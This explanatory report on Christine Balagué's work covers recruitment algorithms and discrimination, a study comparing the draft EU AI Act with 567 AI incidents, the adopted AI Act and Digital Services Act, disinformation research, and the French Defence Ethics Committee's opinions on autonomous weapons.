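The designers saw a high risk of discrimination at the matching stage. An algorithm may reject candidates with unusual careers, for example, or favour those with French-language profiles when the job offer is in French. To prevent this, they removed age, sex, nationality and neighbourhood from the data, and some also removed CV gaps, pregnancy, illness and disability. The designers asked candidates for consent, deleted photos and addresses, and consulted the CNIL, France's data protection authority.

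None of them mentioned fair machine learning, explaining results to candidates or rethinking the categories, although the chair's researchers had written about all three. They also did not list opacity among the risks. They disagreed about who is responsible. Some thought the designer must restrain the algorithm because recruiters have unconscious biases. Others left the recruiter to decide which reasons for rejection are acceptable. A third view was that the algorithm itself is ethical because it does not take a candidate's looks into account.

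The designers focused mainly on discrimination and personal data, which the law already covered. This suggests that regulation influences companies more than their own sense of responsibility does. But the evidence is weak, because the designers were describing their own work and Balagué had no unregulated companies to compare them with.

### 567 incidents and a draft law

The European Commission published its AI proposal in April 2021, after its president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised a common European approach to the human and ethical effects of AI. The draft sorted uses of AI by risk. It banned a few, such as social scoring by public authorities, and allowed "high-risk" uses, including recruitment and credit scoring, if the provider met requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight. For chatbots and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), it mainly required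 that people be told that they were talking to a machine or that the content was artificial. Most other uses had no new obligations.

In *Confronter la proposition de réglementation européenne aux incidents éthiques de l’IA*, Mercadal, John-Mathews and Balagué (2021) compared the proposed European AI regulation with 567 ethical incidents from 2010 to 2021. They wanted to know whether it matched what developers and users of AI do in practice, and how far it could be improved.

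They built their dataset from two collections, one of them by Charles Pownall, who founded the AIAAIC repository of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. Other researchers have since used this repository. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) classifies 202 privacy and ethical incidents from it by type and by the stage of the system's life at which they arose.

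The other collection was the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue with a narrower scope. Its *Indexation des risques liés à l'IA avec des incidents, des problèmes* defines an incident as a harmful or nearly harmful event involving an AI system. A self-driving car that narrowly misses a pedestrian would count, but a warning that such a car might hit someone would not.

Mercadal and colleagues added several of their own variables to analyse the draft. Their abstract includes neither the variables nor any results, so the following cases only illustrate how such a comparison works. If a hiring algorithm ranked women below equally qualified men, a researcher would find recruitment among the draft's high-risk uses and mark the incident as covered. A deepfake of a politician would be covered only by a duty to label it. A social network's news feed that spreads a false rumour would probably not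 be covered.

"Covered" means only that the draft law would have applied. The provider of the hiring algorithm could have completed all the documents and still sold a biased product. Some of the 567 incidents happened outside Europe, and for those the test is whether the draft would have applied to the same system in the EU.

### Which incidents get recorded

The 567 incidents are not a representative sample of the harm AI has done, because a database can include an incident only after someone has noticed it, connected it with an algorithm and published an account of it. A journalist can see a deepfake, for example, but a rejected job applicant may never learn that an algorithm was involved.

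Uneven press coverage can badly distort an estimate of how much a law covers. Suppose that hiring algorithms and deepfakes each cause 100 incidents, and that the press reports 5 of the hiring incidents and 50 of the deepfakes. A law that applied only to hiring would cover half of all the incidents but only 5 of the 55 reported ones, or 9%. The same problem affects any count of reported cases.

The AI Incident Database's maintainers acknowledged in *La première taxonomie des incidents d'IA* that the people who submitted incidents were mostly in the English-speaking world. The database was then only in English, and people at partner organisations had reported much of its original data. This is a serious weakness for a study of a European law, since a scandal covered only in the Polish or Portuguese press could easily be missing.

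The incident data are better for finding gaps in a draft than for measuring them. A single well-documented incident that fits no category shows that the draft has a gap, even if the incident is unusual. But the share of incidents a draft covers depends on who reported them, and so do trends over time. The AI Incident Database had reached incident number 1793 by late October 2026, which could reflect more harm, more use of AI or more thorough reporting.

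The AI Act may eventually lead to better data, because it requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. But the authorities don't have to publish each report, and many uses of AI fall outside the high-risk category.

### What changed in the adopted law

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, after three years of negotiation. The Act has specific rules for several kinds of incident that the draft covered only lightly or not at all.

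| Kind of incident | 2021 proposal | 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring algorithm disadvantages women | High-risk | High-risk |
| Private company runs a harmful social scoring system | No ban | Ban |
| Employer uses AI to read workers' emotions | Duty to inform them | Ban, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Company collects faces from the internet indiscriminately to build a recognition database | No specific ban | Ban |
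| Someone publishes a deepfake of a politician | Labelling | Labelling, plus technical marking by the provider of the AI tool |
| General-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, causes harm | No specific rules | Documentation for most models, and risk assessment for the most powerful |
| News feed spreads a false rumour | Not high-risk | Not high-risk; the Digital Services Act applies to platforms |
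| Military system causes harm | Excluded | Excluded |

None of this shows that Mercadal and colleagues influenced the text. Many organisations criticised the draft, and ChatGPT's release in November 2022 was enough to put general-purpose models on the agenda.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system plays a part in a decision that significantly affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This partly answers the objection in the 2022 fairness paper that a rejected candidate has nothing to challenge, but even an honest employer may struggle to give a meaningful explanation of a score based on thousands of behavioural traces.

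The designers in Balagué's interviews disagreed about who was responsible. The Act settles much of this by dividing the duties between the provider and the employer, and it gives none to the algorithm. The provider has to manage risks and design the system so that people can oversee it, while the employer has to use the system as instructed and assign someone competent to oversee it.

The law also makes Balagué's original choice between company governance and regulation look less stark. Much of what the Act now requires of high-risk systems is responsibility by design. For most of the high-risk uses it lists, including recruitment, the provider checks its own compliance without an outside body. European regulation therefore depends on companies governing themselves well, and a company that treats the check as mere paperwork could undermine it.

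Ruschemeier and Bareis see the Act as a reaction to the growing power of non-European platforms in AI, and as part of the EU's ambition to shape how people use the technology. That ambition is close to the chair's aim of a European model.

The Act is taking effect in stages. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models since August 2025. The 2024 text set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk rules, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, until December 2027 at the latest for recruitment and the other listed uses. The Commission must also consider every year whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. As part of this process, it sent its *Rapport adopté en application de l’article 112, paragraphe 1* (2026) to the other EU institutions in May 2026. In these reviews, the Commission faces much the same question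 as Mercadal and colleagues did in 2021, whether the law's categories fit actual practice.

### Content moderation and the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, which the EU adopted in 2022, covers false rumours in news feeds. Platforms must analyse the risk of disinformation on their services and take technical and human measures to reduce it (Académie des technologies, 2024). These duties apply to the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million users in the EU, which must also pay for independent audits. France already had a 2018 law against the manipulation of information.

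Good in Tech held "Content Moderation in the Age of DSA", a conference on the new law, on 12 and 13 January 2023. According to the invitation from LITEM, the conference's partners were a Sciences Po chair on digital governance and sovereignty, the McCourt Institute, which works on technology governance, and the social science centre MSH Paris-Saclay. Supporters included Arcom, the French media regulator, and DE FACTO, a French project against disinformation.

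The organisers asked whether the new rules were suited to solving the "digital information disorder", meaning fake news, hate speech and algorithms that amplify unreliable content. They invited researchers, regulators and platform representatives, but the invitation does not name the speakers. The second day included a session comparing European and American views of regulation, a round table on how researchers and civil society can audit platforms, and two more round tables on the law.

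No one could yet answer the question from experience, because the largest platforms' duties only began in August 2023. The law regulates how platforms assess and manage risks but does not make false statements illegal, so a platform can comply while much false content stays online. Whether that is a failure depends on how much power one wants companies and regulators to have over lawful speech.

### Balagué's work on disinformation

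Balagué's profile at the Carnegie Endowment also lists her as a member of Arcom's group of experts on online disinformation. Arcom now coordinates enforcement in France of the Digital Services Act, which she also studies.

She was also a member of a working group at the European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded network that studies disinformation. The group was preparing an independent intermediary body between platforms and the researchers who want their data. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, approved researchers can request data from the largest platforms to study risks to society. Without such access, outsiders have to rely heavily on the platforms' own accounts of what their algorithms do. If a researcher requested data to find out whether a video platform recommends false health claims to teenagers, and the platform objected that the data would identify users, the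 independent body could examine both the request and the objection.

Balagué worked on misinformation and the digital information environment at Carnegie in 2024, according to Risk.net, and has since left. The two biographies list her roles but not the positions she took in them, so they are evidence of her expertise and access but don't establish how far she thinks platforms should go in removing content.

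### ChatGPT and the risks of AI

Good in Tech held a webinar on ChatGPT on 31 May, probably in 2023. In the announcement published by LITEM, the organisers said that media coverage was either enthusiastic about technical progress or alarmist about grave dangers to society, the environment and jobs. They wanted to go beyond generalities about ChatGPT by hearing from companies and researchers that had used it.

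Balagué moderated and gave a talk on how researchers saw ChatGPT. Régis Deoux of CGI spoke on "assessing the threat", and Hanan Ouazan of Artefact on generative AI "in real life". Jean-Marie John-Mathews, by then a co-founder of the AI testing company Giskard, spoke about evaluating large language models, the type of system behind ChatGPT.

Practical experience is a good check on speculation, but it has limits. Three of the four speakers came from companies with a commercial interest in the technology, since CGI and Artefact sold digital services and Giskard sold AI testing. A few months of use could show them where ChatGPT makes mistakes at work, but not how it would affect employment over ten years.

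Under her own name, Balagué has mostly written about harms from AI systems already in use. In *The challenge of responsible AI* (2019), she named bias, discrimination, opacity and the opinions built into algorithms as ethical problems in marketing. Her later slides reproduced a much longer list by Wirtz and colleagues, which included manipulation, unemployment, surveillance and unforeseen behaviour by AI. She and Ahmad Haidar also wrote the prize-winning article on the risks of generative AI in the media.

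More recently, Balagué (2025) turned to banks and insurers. *Comment limiter les risques de l'intelligence artificielle en finance ?* covers the risks of AI in finance and ways to limit them. According to World Economic Forum figures she cited, financial companies spent $35 billion on AI in 2023 and were expected to spend $97 billion in 2027. She observed that the benefits, such as faster loan decisions and fraud detection, were well known, but that fewer publications dealt with the problems.

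Balagué has no known public position on whether advanced AI could escape human control.

### The Defence Ethics Committee on autonomous weapons

Balagué has also been a member of the French Defence Ethics Committee, which advised the government on human control over weapons. The Ministère des Armées' *Liste des membres du Comité d’éthique de la défense* dates her membership to 2020, so she was a member when the committee issued its *Avis sur l’intégration de l’autonomie dans les systèmes d’armes létaux* in April 2021, at the request of the armed forces minister. The opinion is collective, so none of it can be attributed to her personally.

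The committee distinguished between fully and partly autonomous weapons. A fully autonomous weapon could change its own operating rules, including those for engaging targets, beyond the limits its commanders had set, and could act without their assessment of the situation. A partly autonomous weapon could identify and even attack targets, but only with technical safeguards and on a task that commanders had assigned for a limited time and area.

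The committee rejected the use, manufacture and export of fully autonomous weapons. It argued that they would break the chain of command, offer no assurance of complying with the laws of war and violate French military ethics. It still wanted research to continue, so that France could defend itself if an enemy used such weapons.

The committee accepted partly autonomous weapons under strict conditions. Commanders must set the objective, the limits and the rules of engagement for every mission, and only they may change the objective or cancel the mission. One weapon must not be able to give another a task outside the original limits. The committee saw possible gains in speed, precision and the protection of soldiers, but also risks of escalation, cyberattack and unclear responsibility.

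A French parliamentary report of July 2020 had defined autonomous weapons as those able to choose and attack a target alone in a changing environment. A drone that searches a fixed area for an hour and attacks any tank it recognises would probably be autonomous by that definition, but the committee could accept it because commanders set the area, the time and the type of target. The committee's refusal therefore applies to a narrow class of weapons, which by France's own account did not yet exist. It would do little to reassure critics who object to any machine choosing whom to kill.

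The committee was firmer on responsibility. It pointed out that people set the rules for the programs behind every "autonomous" machine, so human responsibility can never be waived. In Balagué's interviews, however, some designers had said that the algorithm itself was responsible in recruitment.

The committee returned to the subject after June 2024 in a broader opinion, Vie publique's *Avis sur l’usage des technologies d’intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*. It recommended that commanders be able to vary the level of automation with the circumstances. It also recommended that soldiers learn to recognise when an AI system is failing and take back control, and that they keep the skills to fight without it.
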